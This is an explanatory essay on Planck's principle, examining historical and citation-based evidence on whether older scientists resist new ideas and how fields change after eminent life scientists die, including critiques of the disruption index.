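# How senior researchers sustain dominant approaches, and what happens when they leave

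## What does it mean for senior researchers to keep a paradigm alive?

Planck's principle, named after the German physicist Max Planck, is the claim that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and a new generation replaces them. People often shorten it to "science advances one funeral at a time." The broader worry is that established researchers can keep a way of doing science going for a working lifetime, even when something better is available, through their convictions, reputations and posts.

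### Planck's remark

Planck wrote in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* (1949) that a new truth does not win by persuading the people who oppose it, but "because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it. He was looking back on a dispute about heat, not quantum theory.

When a hot body warms a cold one, nobody can completely undo the process without leaving some other change behind. Planck, following the physicist Rudolf Clausius, considered this irreversibility the core of the second law of thermodynamics. A rival school, the Energeticists, thought that heat passing from hot to cold was just like a weight sinking. Planck insisted that heat was different, because a sinking weight can lift another weight, so in the ideal case everything can be put back. He believed he had a conclusive proof, but he could not get a hearing "against the authority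 of men like Ostwald, Helm and Mach", the senior figures on the other side.

The episode that prompted Planck's remark fits it rather badly. By his own account, an argument did change the general opinion, but it was Ludwig Boltzmann's. Boltzmann derived the one-way character of heat from the behaviour of atoms, and Planck thought the outcome would have been the same without his own contribution. Planck was also an opponent who changed his mind. He admitted to having been indifferent and even somewhat hostile to the atomic theory. He wrongly held that entropy, the quantity whose growth marks a process as irreversible, always increases, while Boltzmann held that it increases only with very high probability. Then in 1900, in his early forties, Planck needed Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to make physical sense of his own formula for radiation, and he adopted it.

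### Paradigms, fame and close colleagues

The remark's later fame is partly due to Thomas Kuhn, who quoted it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and supplied the terms people still use to discuss it. A paradigm is the set of questions, methods and standards that researchers in a field share and take for granted. Kuhn thought a paradigm grew out of an exemplary achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that drew people away from competing schools and left them plenty of problems to solve. He called solving those problems normal science. Researchers doing normal science try out solutions without questioning the paradigm, much as chess players try out moves without questioning the rules. Sometimes the ablest people in the field repeatedly fail to solve an important problem. Researchers then lose confidence in the paradigm, a rival appears, and the field may abandon the old paradigm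 for an incompatible one. Kuhn called this a scientific revolution. For example, physicists took light to consist of particles in the eighteenth century, waves in the nineteenth and photons in the twentieth.

Reputation matters too, for reasons that have little to do with what scientists believe about nature. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who already have are given more. It appeared mainly in joint papers, where readers remember the one name they know, and in cases where two people of unequal standing made the same discovery independently. His evidence was testimony, but it came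 from people who had benefited from the effect and had no personal reason to complain about it.

Credit soon brings scientists laboratories, money and attention, which help them produce their next piece of work. Bucchi, in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, describes how a British committee refused the chemist Harold Kroto a grant in 1996, then reversed its decision after the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced two hours later that he would share the Nobel Prize. Attention is scarcer than money. Merton cited a finding that any one chemist reads only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and he proposed that a well-known name makes a new contribution more visible. This can help science when the contribution is good, but it disadvantages lesser-known researchers who had the same idea.

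Eminent researchers also belong to invisible colleges, which are informal networks of people at different institutions who work on the same problems and deal with one another directly. In *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Diana Crane recalled that the research behind her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* began when she and a few others wanted to know whether scientists in a research area formed social groups in any meaningful sense or simply read each other's papers. They found that scientists did form groups. Crane described her general model of how such groups grow and change as highly speculative, since the data were limited and each study had looked at a single point in time. Still, the basic finding complicates a simple reading of Planck, because a circle of colleagues can outlive any one of its members.

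### Three claims in one remark

Writers use Planck's remark to support different claims. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) write in *Innovation by Displacement* that research on the deaths of elite scientists has confirmed what Planck said. They cite *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), which examined what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists after the scientists died. That study measured publications and funding, not whether anybody had changed their mind. Azoulay and colleagues say that earlier tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists accept new paradigms more slowly than novices. Evidence can therefore support one version of Planck's principle while another remains in doubt.

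The literal version is slow conversion, in which older researchers take longer than younger ones to accept a new idea, or never accept it. Testing this requires data on when people of different ages accepted the same idea, such as historians have collected for Darwin's theory of evolution. A delay that grew with age would support the claim, while no delay, or earlier acceptance by older researchers, would count against it. But age usually goes with years of investment in the old paradigm, so it is hard to tell which one causes a delay. Kuhn thought that the people who start a revolution are usually either very young or new to the field, which are different things. Comparing sixty-year-olds who have just arrived from another discipline with thirty-five-year-olds who have built careers on the old method would help separate the two. If the first group converts easily and the second does not,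 then investment explains the delay better than age does.

Deterrence means that an eminent person's presence puts off people who have not yet entered the field, whether or not anyone inside it has a closed mind. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman said that scientists have more ideas than time, and may ask whether an idea is so controversial that getting it noticed will take too much energy. A star aged forty should deter people as effectively as one aged seventy, and neither needs to do anything unfriendly. Evidence for deterrence would be a rise in work by outsiders after the star has gone, beyond any rise that would have happened anyway. Flat entry would count against it, and so would an equal rise in similar fields whose star stayed. A rise that came entirely from the star's former students would not support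 it, because they were never outsiders.

The reproduction claim is that an approach can stay dominant without any eminent person. Hiring committees pick people who trained in the prevailing approach, funders judge proposals by its standards, and authors cite the papers that everyone cites, so the approach continues whoever is in charge. Li and colleagues use Chu and Evans's phrase "durable dominance" to describe how canonical works in large, mature fields crowd out newer ones. The claim gains support if an approach keeps its share of posts, grants and citations after its leaders leave, especially if a rival performs as well on tests that both sides accept. Without such a rival, the approach may have kept its share because it is better. If its share collapsed soon after a leader left, while the committees and grant rules stayed the same, that would be evidence against the claim.

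Gatekeeping, or established researchers' control over grants, publication, jobs or mentoring, can be a form of either deterrence or reproduction. In 1887, for example, the University of Göttingen gave Planck's essay on energy second prize and awarded no first prize. The judges had objected to his remarks on a law of Wilhelm Weber's. Weber was the professor of physics there, and Planck had sided with Hermann von Helmholtz in a dispute between the two men. Planck was fairly sure that this had cost him the prize. If Weber's personal influence decided the matter, the obstacle would have disappeared when he left, but it would have remained if the faculty had come to treat his law as part of competent physics.

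All three claims can be true of the same field, but they imply different outcomes after a leader leaves. If deterrence is strong, newcomers should arrive within a few years, whereas if reproduction is strong, little should happen. If slow conversion is the main obstacle, a single departure will hardly matter, because opinion shifts only as a whole cohort retires. The remedies also differ. Compulsory retirement might help with slow conversion but would not change the grant rules.

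### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing a field before and after its leading figure leaves is not enough to show the effect of the departure, because research fields also grow, peak and fade for other reasons. Azoulay and colleagues found this pattern in their raw averages. Publications in the subfields that lost a star rose until roughly two years before the death and then declined, and publications in similar subfields whose star lived did much the same. Anyone who looked only at the subfields with a death might well blame the death for a decline that would have happened anyway.

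The standard way to address this problem is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that experienced an event with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose the leader of field A dies while the leader of field B, a similar field, keeps working. The invented figures below are for the number of papers outsiders publish in each field per year.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
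|---|---|---|---|
| Field A (leader dies) | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Field B (leader stays) | 42 | 24 | −18 |

Outsiders published fewer papers in both fields, but the drop was larger in field B. If field A had fallen by 18 papers a year, as field B did, it would have gone from 40 to 22. It fell only to 30, so the estimated effect of the leader's death is (30 − 40) − (24 − 42) = +8 papers a year, whereas field A alone would have suggested a loss of 10. Comparing proportions makes more sense when fields differ greatly in size. Field A kept 75 percent of its outside papers and field B about 57 percent, so field A ended up with about 31 percent more than if it had followed field B. The statistical model that Azoulay and colleagues use also works in proportions, and it adjusts for the age of the subfield and the calendar year.

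The comparison is valid only if field B shows what field A would have done without the event. The two fields can differ in size, but they must have been following parallel trends beforehand. If field B had already been declining faster, we could not attribute the 8 extra papers to the event. To find comparison subfields, Azoulay and colleagues started from a paper by a star who later died and looked in the same journal and year for papers by stars who lived. They kept papers with similar numbers of authors and citations whose star was within five years of the deceased star's age. They did not match on how much each subfield was publishing, so the similar paths of the two groups up to the death are reassuring.

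Even if two fields have parallel histories, some other shock may have hit only one of them at the time of the departure, which is one reason to compare many pairs. Deaths are also stronger evidence than resignations. Scientists seldom die because their subfield is running out of ideas, but they may well resign or move on for that reason, in which case the state of the field explains the departure rather than resulting from it.

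### Persistence is not proof of error

Even clear evidence that an approach has outlasted its rivals would not show that anything had gone wrong. Kuhn quoted Planck to correct the moral usually drawn from him, and denied that lifelong resistance to a new paradigm violates scientific standards. In his view, resisters are confident that the old paradigm will eventually solve its problems, and the same confidence leads scientists to push a paradigm hard enough to learn exactly where it fails. He also thought that most scientists can be won over in one way or another, even if a few of the older ones never are.

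Some methods and ideas last because they are useful. Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring the quantity of protein in a sample is still among the most cited in molecular biology. Li and colleagues attribute this to the method's usefulness and to the fact that nothing has displaced it. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, similarly told Undark that a star researcher's ideas win acceptance because they have allowed research to advance.

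This defence has a limit. Kuhn compared the choice between theories to natural selection, which picks the most viable of the existing alternatives. He thought it useless to ask whether some absent alternative would have done better. That seems too quick when researchers are deterred from proposing alternatives, since an alternative may be absent precisely because they stayed away. An approach that has beaten well-funded rivals on shared tests has earned its position, but survival is much weaker evidence of merit when nobody was willing to challenge the approach.

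The same question arises in AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The field is young, and most of the handful of people who set its first research agendas are still active. Deterrence and reproduction could therefore shape what newcomers work on long before the first generation dies out.

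## Do scientists become less open to new ideas as they age?

Like Planck, Charles Darwin and Antoine Lavoisier expected older scientists to accept new ideas slowly. In a passage that the science blog Nintil reproduces, Darwin looked "with confidence to the future, to young and rising naturalists". Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory of burning replaced the belief in a substance called phlogiston, was pleased to see young people take up chemistry without prejudice. Historians have since checked both cases.

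### Darwin, oxygen and plate tectonics

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond compared the ages of British scientists with the dates at which they accepted that species evolve. The sample was 78 scientists, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, and the period ran from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* was published, to 1869. Most had accepted evolution by 1869, and the small minority who had not were almost ten years older on average than those who had. Among those who accepted it, though, age in 1859 did not predict how quickly they did so.

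Hektoen International sums this up as age having had no influence, but that is true only of the converts. The few hold-outs fit Planck's description well, but they did not stop other British scientists from changing their minds within ten years, much less time than a new generation needs to grow up.

In *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), H. Gilman McCann studied papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that older authors used Lavoisier's oxygen theory less than younger ones did. However, this link with age appeared only after 1785, when chemists were converting in large numbers. The first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier.

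Peter Messeri found a sharper version of the same sequence in geology. For *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), he read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year in which each switched from assuming that continents were fixed to doing research that assumed they moved. Before 1966, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and the few who accepted it were much more senior. Scientists who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and the gap was 23 years for those who switched in 1964. In 1966 and 1967, discoveries about the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes convinced many geologists. Younger scientists then switched faster, so the age gap narrowed and eventually reversed.

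Messeri attributed this pattern to career risk. While most of a field regards an idea as heresy, adopting it can damage a scientist's reputation or lead to the loss of a job, and established scientists can take that risk more safely than newcomers. Once the idea is respectable, the risk largely disappears and willingness to change matters more, which makes the young more likely to adopt it. Much the same sort of young scientist could therefore be cautious in 1963 and an eager convert in 1968. The average ages of early adopters are rough because they come from a handful of people, but if resistance simply grew with age, those adopters should have been younger.

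Even Planck's dispute had little to do with age. Messeri noted that Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the opponents Planck named, was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, whose argument won people over, was fourteen years older.

Diamond later ran a similar test on economic historians in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past, and it required skills that many established historians had never learned. Even so, he found that age had at most a weak effect on whether historians accepted it.

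All four of these ideas were eventually accepted. Studies of this kind probably understate resistance, because they leave out any good ideas that senior scientists blocked completely. The measured delay also depends on the starting date. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was fiercely attacked in the 1920s, some forty years before the geologists Messeri studied changed their minds. But most of the field came round within about five years of the discoveries of 1966 and 1967. The later starting date seems fairer, because Wegener never had a workable account of what moved the continents.

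### Following millions of careers

Historians can read what scientists wrote to work out when a few dozen of them accepted a new theory. More recent researchers have studied millions of careers using vocabulary and citations, which do not directly show whether anyone accepted a theory.

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for terms that were new at the time, then checked how long the authors had been active. On average, early-career researchers were more likely to try newer ideas, as The EDU Ledger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas* reports. The analysis covered more than 20 million papers, according to Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015). Packalen and Bhattacharya also found that senior researchers were more likely to publish on hot topics when supervising a younger scientist.

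The most widely discussed recent study is *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, by Cui, Lin and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2026. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes a sample of 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. The study distinguished two kinds of creativity: novelty (linking ideas that nobody had connected before) and disruption (replacing established ideas with new ones). Novelty rose and disruption fell with academic age, counted from a scientist's first publication.

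Older scientists also cited older work, and the average age of a scientist's references rose by about one month for each year of their career. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier working paper by Cui, Wu and Evans, found that this average rose from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. The work a scientist cited most often tended to date from just before their own first paper. Some of this pattern may not reflect a closed mind, since someone who has published for thirty years has thirty years of their own papers to cite. But scientists who were slow to accept new ideas would show roughly the same pattern, because they would keep citing the literature from their training.

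Cui and colleagues also tried to measure resistance more directly, by counting critical citations. In the working paper, they used software to classify 236 million citations and found that the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over a thirty-year career, and that scientists were more likely to criticise people younger than themselves. However, the software counted any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as critical, and comparing results is a normal part of science. For the later study, they prepared 20,000 hand-labelled examples using a stricter definition, under which the citing author had to challenge or question the cited work or express a different view. Two senior scientists checked a sample of 100 labels and found 89 percent of them accurate.

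James Evans and Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the study, describe its results differently. Evans told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Wu, in Biocompare's *As Scientists Age Disruptive Ideas Fade*, said that they "are not less creative, they are just creative differently". Wu's description is closer to what the team measured. A critical citation may be justified, and even a mistaken critic can be useful. The *Science* article, as quoted in Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026), gives Albert Einstein as its example of a disruptor turned gatekeeper. Einstein spent his later years devising paradoxes to show that quantum mechanics was wrong or incomplete. Physicists later observed some of the strange effects these paradoxes described, which strengthened the theory.

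### The disruption index

The finding that disruption falls with age depends on a citation measure called the disruption index, or CD index. To score a paper, one counts three groups of later papers. Let A be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and C the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is:

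D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

D runs from −1 to +1. Suppose five later papers cite a paper but none of its references, three cite both, and two cite only the references. Then D = (5 − 3) / 10 = 0.2. The reasoning is that if later authors stop citing the older works, the new paper has probably replaced them.

| Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small invented example | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
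| Invented paper with 500 citations in a busy field | 300 | 200 | 1,500 | 0.05 |
| Larrègue and Gingras's example | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row comes from *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a June 2026 reply by the sociologists of science Larrègue and Gingras. They argued that the index detects changes in what people cite, which may not reflect changes in what they think. A paper can score 0.33 with only three citations, too few to indicate a scientific revolution. Yet Li and colleagues found that a score above 0.3 was enough to put a paper in the most disruptive 1 percent of 41 million articles.

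Oddities like this would average out over millions of papers if they were unrelated to career age. But papers with few citations are more likely to get extreme scores. If young researchers' papers attract fewer citations, more of them will reach the top of the ranking by chance.

Missing references cause a separate problem. If a database records no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of +1. Michael Park and colleagues famously reported a steep fall in average disruption since 1945. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Nature* that papers with no recorded references largely explain this result (Curry and Waltman, 2026, *Disruption eruption*). Park's team rejected the criticism, and the two sides are still arguing.

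That dispute is about the history of science as a whole, but it could also affect research on careers. A main result of Cui and colleagues concerns 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more. To fit between 1960 and 2020, a career that long must have begun by 1980, so these scientists' early papers are also old papers. A fault that inflated the scores of old papers would make the scientists look more disruptive in their youth. Ranking each paper only against others from the same year would reduce the problem.

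Perhaps the evidence most awkward for the study comes from Evans himself. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) divides citations by how later authors use a paper. Some authors cite it together with other work that builds on it, which suggests that it founded a line of research. Others cite it on its own, as they might cite a piece of software. A paper on ImageJ, a program for analysing scientific images, gets a high disruption score this way without having overturned anything. Fang and Evans found that about 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive were of this stand-alone kind.

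Fang and Evans then found that older scientists were slightly more likely to produce foundational work and much less likely to produce stand-alone work. Their foundation score was also better than the disruption index at identifying papers that won Nobel Prizes. If they are right, the decline in disruption with age would mostly mean that older scientists produce fewer tools, datasets and other self-contained work for people to reuse. It would have little to do with the field-changing discoveries people usually have in mind when they quote Planck.

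Comparisons between countries are another reason for caution. Cui and colleagues wrote that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work. When Larrègue and Gingras replotted the team's data for 2010 and added the missing country names, Iraq and Nigeria came first.

| Country | Papers with a positive disruption score | Average academic age of authors |
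|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 5.2 years |
| Nigeria | 56% | 5.5 years |
| China | 26.9% | 5.4 years |

These workforces were almost the same age, so age cannot explain why Iraq's share was more than twice China's. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems may cite national literature instead of the works everyone else cites. This is a good reason to ignore the country ranking, but a weaker objection to the results for individual careers, because comparing scientists with their younger selves removes most of these national differences.

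### The end of compulsory retirement

Until 1994, US universities could make professors retire at seventy. The change let Cui and colleagues study ageing without relying only on comparisons between older and younger people. They used the difference-in-differences method to compare the references of US and British scientists before and after 1994. They concluded that ending compulsory retirement had "caused a sustained shift toward citing older literature among U.S. scientists".

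Larrègue and Gingras pointed out that the estimates were statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, and even then the difference was about 0.3 years (three to four months). Some delay makes sense, because professors reach seventy in different years and the workforce would age gradually. But the gap should then have kept growing after 1999, where the original comparison ended.

Larrègue and Gingras found almost no gap between US and British papers in a longer series from the Web of Science, a citation database. Between 1995 and 2024, the average reference was 10 years old in US papers and 9.9 years old in British ones. They did find a modest gap in OpenAlex, the database that Cui's team had used, but it opened around 1989, five years before the reform, so the two countries were not following the parallel pre-reform trends that the method requires. References had also been getting older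 in both countries long before 1994, with no visible jump afterwards.

The reform may have changed the workforce too little to test the idea. According to a study that Nintil quotes, the fall in retirements since 1993 accounts for only 8 percent of the rise in US scientists' average age, and the ageing of the large baby-boom generation accounts for much more. Any effect of so small a change on citations would be hard to detect, so the comparison offers little evidence for or against an effect of age.

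Larrègue and Gingras also point out that France, Germany and Switzerland still have compulsory retirement but do not score higher than the United States on disruption. They reject the index used in this comparison, so the comparison can show only that Cui's data fit Cui's conclusion poorly.

### Disruption that lasts

In October 2026 another team published a result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that at first seems to contradict the *Science* article. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presented it as challenging the idea that scientists become less innovative with age. Wang Fang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, gives a fuller account in Chinese. The team analysed more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 researchers with careers of over forty years.

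These researchers wanted to know whether disruptive papers stay important or soon give way to newer work. They used the CD index to find highly disruptive papers, then examined how later literature cited each one. They counted a paper as still influential if later authors cited it alongside work that had built on it, and as displaced if those authors cited only the newer work.

The chance of producing a highly disruptive paper fell over a career, much as in Cui's study, but the chance of producing one whose disruption lasted rose from about 1 percent at the start to about 2.2 percent after forty years. The latter figure is not the share of senior scientists' papers that have a lasting effect.

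The increase does not show that older scientists have better ideas. According to the study, senior scientists may attract more citations, media attention and funding, which could keep their papers prominent for longer. This would be an example of Merton's Matthew effect. Sam Arts of KU Leuven told Wang that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as lasting intellectual influence. Kenneth Huang of the National University of Singapore warned against concluding that ageing causes more durable breakthroughs.

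Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University raised a problem that affects nearly all of this research. A young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper because a well-known name will help. The author list then doesn't show who had the idea. The same uncertainty applies to Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding about supervisors, who may be following their students into new topics or choosing those topics for them.

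### Age or years in the same field?

Most of the large studies measure time since a scientist's first paper, so someone who starts research at forty-five counts as young. These studies cannot separate the effects of age from those of years invested in a subject, but studying scientists who change fields can partly do so.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million scientists who published between 1900 and 2020 and measured how quickly each entered new fields as they published more papers. The number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is their number of papers and β varies from person to person. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each time his output doubled, his number of fields rose by about 65 percent (2^0.72 ≈ 1.65). For the physicist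 Giovanni Abbiendi, whose β was 0.23, the increase was about 17 percent.

The researchers compared generalists, the quarter of scientists with the highest β, to specialists, the quarter with the lowest. In a sample of 87,419 people with careers of at least forty years, generalists were more likely to produce highly disruptive papers at every career stage. Late in their careers, they did about as well as specialists who were starting out. The paper's description of innovation as sustained is slightly generous, because disruption fell with career age in every group, including generalists. Generalists also published fewer papers a year than specialists.

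In the working paper, Cui and colleagues found that scientists cited newer work if they moved to another institution, took up new topics or collaborated with younger people. Lin and colleagues found that generalists were less likely to keep returning to the literature they had read early on. These findings suggest that scientists can renew their ideas well into their careers, and that part of what looks like ageing comes from keeping the same institution, topics and collaborators.

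The comparison has weaknesses. The scientists chose whether to change fields, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. Lin and colleagues also relied on the disruption index. A scientist who works in several fields may have readers in several fields, and readers in distant fields are more likely to cite a paper without also citing its references. Some of the generalists' advantage could therefore come from the stand-alone citations that Fang and Evans identified.

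Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, does start to decline in people's thirties, according to Nintil's review of the research. But the review also finds that a scientist's most-cited work can come at almost any point in a career. Prizewinning work tends to come earlier, at an average age of 44 for Nobel-winning research since 1995. This may be partly because Nobel committees do not give prizes to the dead, so scientists who do their best work late have less time to be recognised. The age at which scientists produce breakthroughs does not show how open they are to other people's ideas.

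The historical cases remain the best evidence on how readily scientists accept new ideas, and they show no steady decline in openness with age. Older scientists were overrepresented among the last opponents of evolution, but also among the first supporters of plate tectonics. The citation studies make a stronger case that scientists stay attached to the literature they learned early in their careers, though they don't show how much of this is due to age. This attachment need not hold anyone else back. When eminent life scientists died, the deaths of the younger ones changed their fields most, which is hard to explain if old age is the main obstacle.

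## What happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies?

The finding about younger deaths comes from a 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues, which is still the main evidence on how a field changes after a leading scientist dies. After these deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published much less in the same subfields, and everyone else published slightly more. The extra papers came mostly from outsiders and were cited unusually often. This is good evidence that an eminent scientist's presence affects who works on a problem, but weaker evidence for Planck's claim about generations.

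### Finding the stars and their subfields

The researchers began with 12,935 elite academic life scientists in the United States, roughly 5 percent of the profession. Each met at least one of eight criteria, such as exceptional funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. On average they had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the NIH.

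Azoulay and colleagues call these deaths premature only in the sense that the scientists were still working. The median age at death was 61, and the list includes Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine and died at 80.

The next task was to decide which papers belonged to each star's subfields. Citations and co-authorship would have been a poor guide, because the researchers wanted to know whether those very things changed after a death. They used the "related articles" tool in PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical papers. The tool compares the words in titles and abstracts, along with subject keywords that professional indexers assign to each paper. It scores the similarity of two papers, a and b, by adding up a product over every topic j:

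Similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) / √f(j)

Here λ is larger when paper x uses the topic heavily, and f is the topic's frequency across the whole database. Two papers therefore score highly when both often use the same rare terms. For example, sharing a keyword for a particular yeast protein raises the score more than sharing the keyword for yeast.

In the life sciences, the last author of a paper is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper on which a star was last author in the five years before death, the researchers treated the related articles as one subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields, about seven per star. The average subfield contained 76 papers by the year of the death, and half of the pairs of subfields for the same star shared no papers. A subfield in this sense is closer to a single research problem than to what most people call a field.

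### The example of Ira Herskowitz

Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was last author on 12 papers between 1998 and 2002, so he had 12 subfields, one for each paper. One of the papers, published in *Science* in 1998, examined gene activity as budding yeast forms spores.

PubMed linked Herskowitz's paper to 72 other research articles. In the study's online appendix, *Does Science One Funeral at a Time?* [sic], Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin report that 22 of the 72 cited his paper and that his paper cited eight of them, so a boundary based on direct citation would have left out more than half. Eight of the 72 had one of his past or present collaborators among their authors.

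The researchers then looked for similar papers whose last author was a star who had not died. They found ten, all published in *Science* in 1998. One was a study of the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. By the end of 2003 the two papers had 514 and 344 citations, which put both in the top 1 percent for their age. The researchers used Perelson's subfield as a comparison, as if he had died in 2003.

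Yeast spores and hepatitis C have little in common, so comparing this one pair would prove nothing. The full study had 31,142 comparison subfields, about ten for each subfield that lost a star scientist.

### The equation

The statistical model predicts the number of papers in a given subfield in a given year:

Expected papers = exp[β₀ + β₁ After + β₂ (After × Lost) + f(Age) + δ + γ]

"After" changes from 0 to 1 in the year after the death, or after the imaginary death in a comparison subfield. "Lost" is 1 only for subfields whose star actually died. The term γ is a separate constant for each subfield, so the model compares each subfield with its own past. The terms f(Age) and δ adjust for the subfield's age and the calendar year. The term β₁ captures any shift common to both groups around the time of the death, so β₂ is the estimated effect of losing the star.

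Because the terms are in an exponent, β₂ corresponds to a change of 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) percent. For the star's former collaborators, β₂ was −0.232. Since e^−0.232 is about 0.793, their output was 20.7 percent lower than the model would otherwise have predicted.

### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from everyone else

The results for grants closely matched those for papers.

| Authors | Papers in the subfield | NIH grants behind those papers |
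|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators of the star | −20.7% | −23% |
| Non-collaborators | +8.6% | +12% |
| Everyone | +5.2% (could be chance) | +5% (could be chance) |

After a star scientist died, collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while non-collaborators published 8.6 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the two groups' combined output rose by roughly 5 percent (0.11 × −20.7 + 0.89 × 8.6). These counts exclude the star's own papers, which had made up about 15 percent of the average subfield, so the rise does not mean that the subfield as a whole published more than it would have if the star had lived.

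The timing supports the idea that the deaths caused the changes. After a death, the fall in collaborators' papers and the rise in non-collaborators' papers both grew year by year, and within five years the non-collaborators' extra papers made up for the collaborators' lost ones. This slow growth fits better with researchers needing time to win grants, run experiments and publish than with a brief flurry of tributes, which would have faded by then.

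In absolute terms the change is small. Non-collaborators published an average of 3.3 papers a year in each subfield, so an 8.6 percent increase is just under 0.3 of a paper a year. When the researchers modelled the number of papers rather than the proportional change, they got 0.4. These estimates amount to one extra paper in each subfield every two and a half to three and a half years, or two or three extra papers a year across all of a typical star's subfields. Undark's phrase "a small burst of activity" seems more accurate than "surge", the word Azoulay and colleagues use.

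The estimated size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. When Azoulay and colleagues combined all of a star's subfields into one, papers by non-collaborators rose 28 percent. They describe this as quite similar to the main result, although it is more than three times as large. When they kept only one randomly chosen comparison subfield for each subfield that lost a star, the rise was 5 percent and could have been due to chance. All these versions show an increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

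### What the new papers were like

The increase was heavily concentrated among papers that later became influential. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations against all biomedical papers published in the same year, then estimated the change separately for each citation band.

| Citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
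| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The average subfield had received only 1.3 papers in the top 1 percent from non-collaborators by the time the star died. On the sample's averages, a 38 percent rise means roughly one extra such paper a year for every forty subfields. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that mediocre researchers were simply filling a gap.

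Citation counts are an imperfect measure of quality, however. Once a star stops publishing, authors who would have cited the star's next paper have to cite someone else's. Some of the rise could therefore be credit shifting to other researchers, much as Merton's work on fame would predict, and citation counts alone cannot show how much.

The new papers dealt with the subfield's main problems. Non-collaborators published 12 percent more of the papers most similar to the star's own, but no more at the edges of the subfield. The new papers cited different literature, however. Papers that cited nothing else from the subfield increased by 14 percent, while those that cited at least one earlier paper from it did not increase. Papers with mostly recent references became more common, while those with older references did not. In Herskowitz's case, this would mean people still studying how yeast forms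 spores, but using recent ideas from outside that line of research.

Some newcomers still cited the star's work. Papers that did so rose by 8 percent, compared with 16 percent for papers that did not. The newcomers also do not appear to have overturned earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues used an early form of the disruption index, which leaves out later papers that cite only a work's references. They found growth in the middle of the range, but no increase among the most or least disruptive papers. The index is flawed, but its results here agree with the evidence on topics. The researchers conclude that the subfields went through many small changes of direction, and they do not describe these as paradigm shifts in Kuhn's sense.

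### Outsiders, but not necessarily young ones

Most of the growth came from authors who had never published in the star's subfield before, though the researchers had half expected the star's rivals within it to take over. These outsiders wrote about half of the subfield's papers. The researchers identified them by calculating what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to the subfield.

A broader version of the test, which counted earlier work in any of the star's subfields, produced a similar result. Papers by established scientists with no earlier work in those subfields rose by 12 percent. Papers by scientists who had done more than about a third of their work there fell by 7 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

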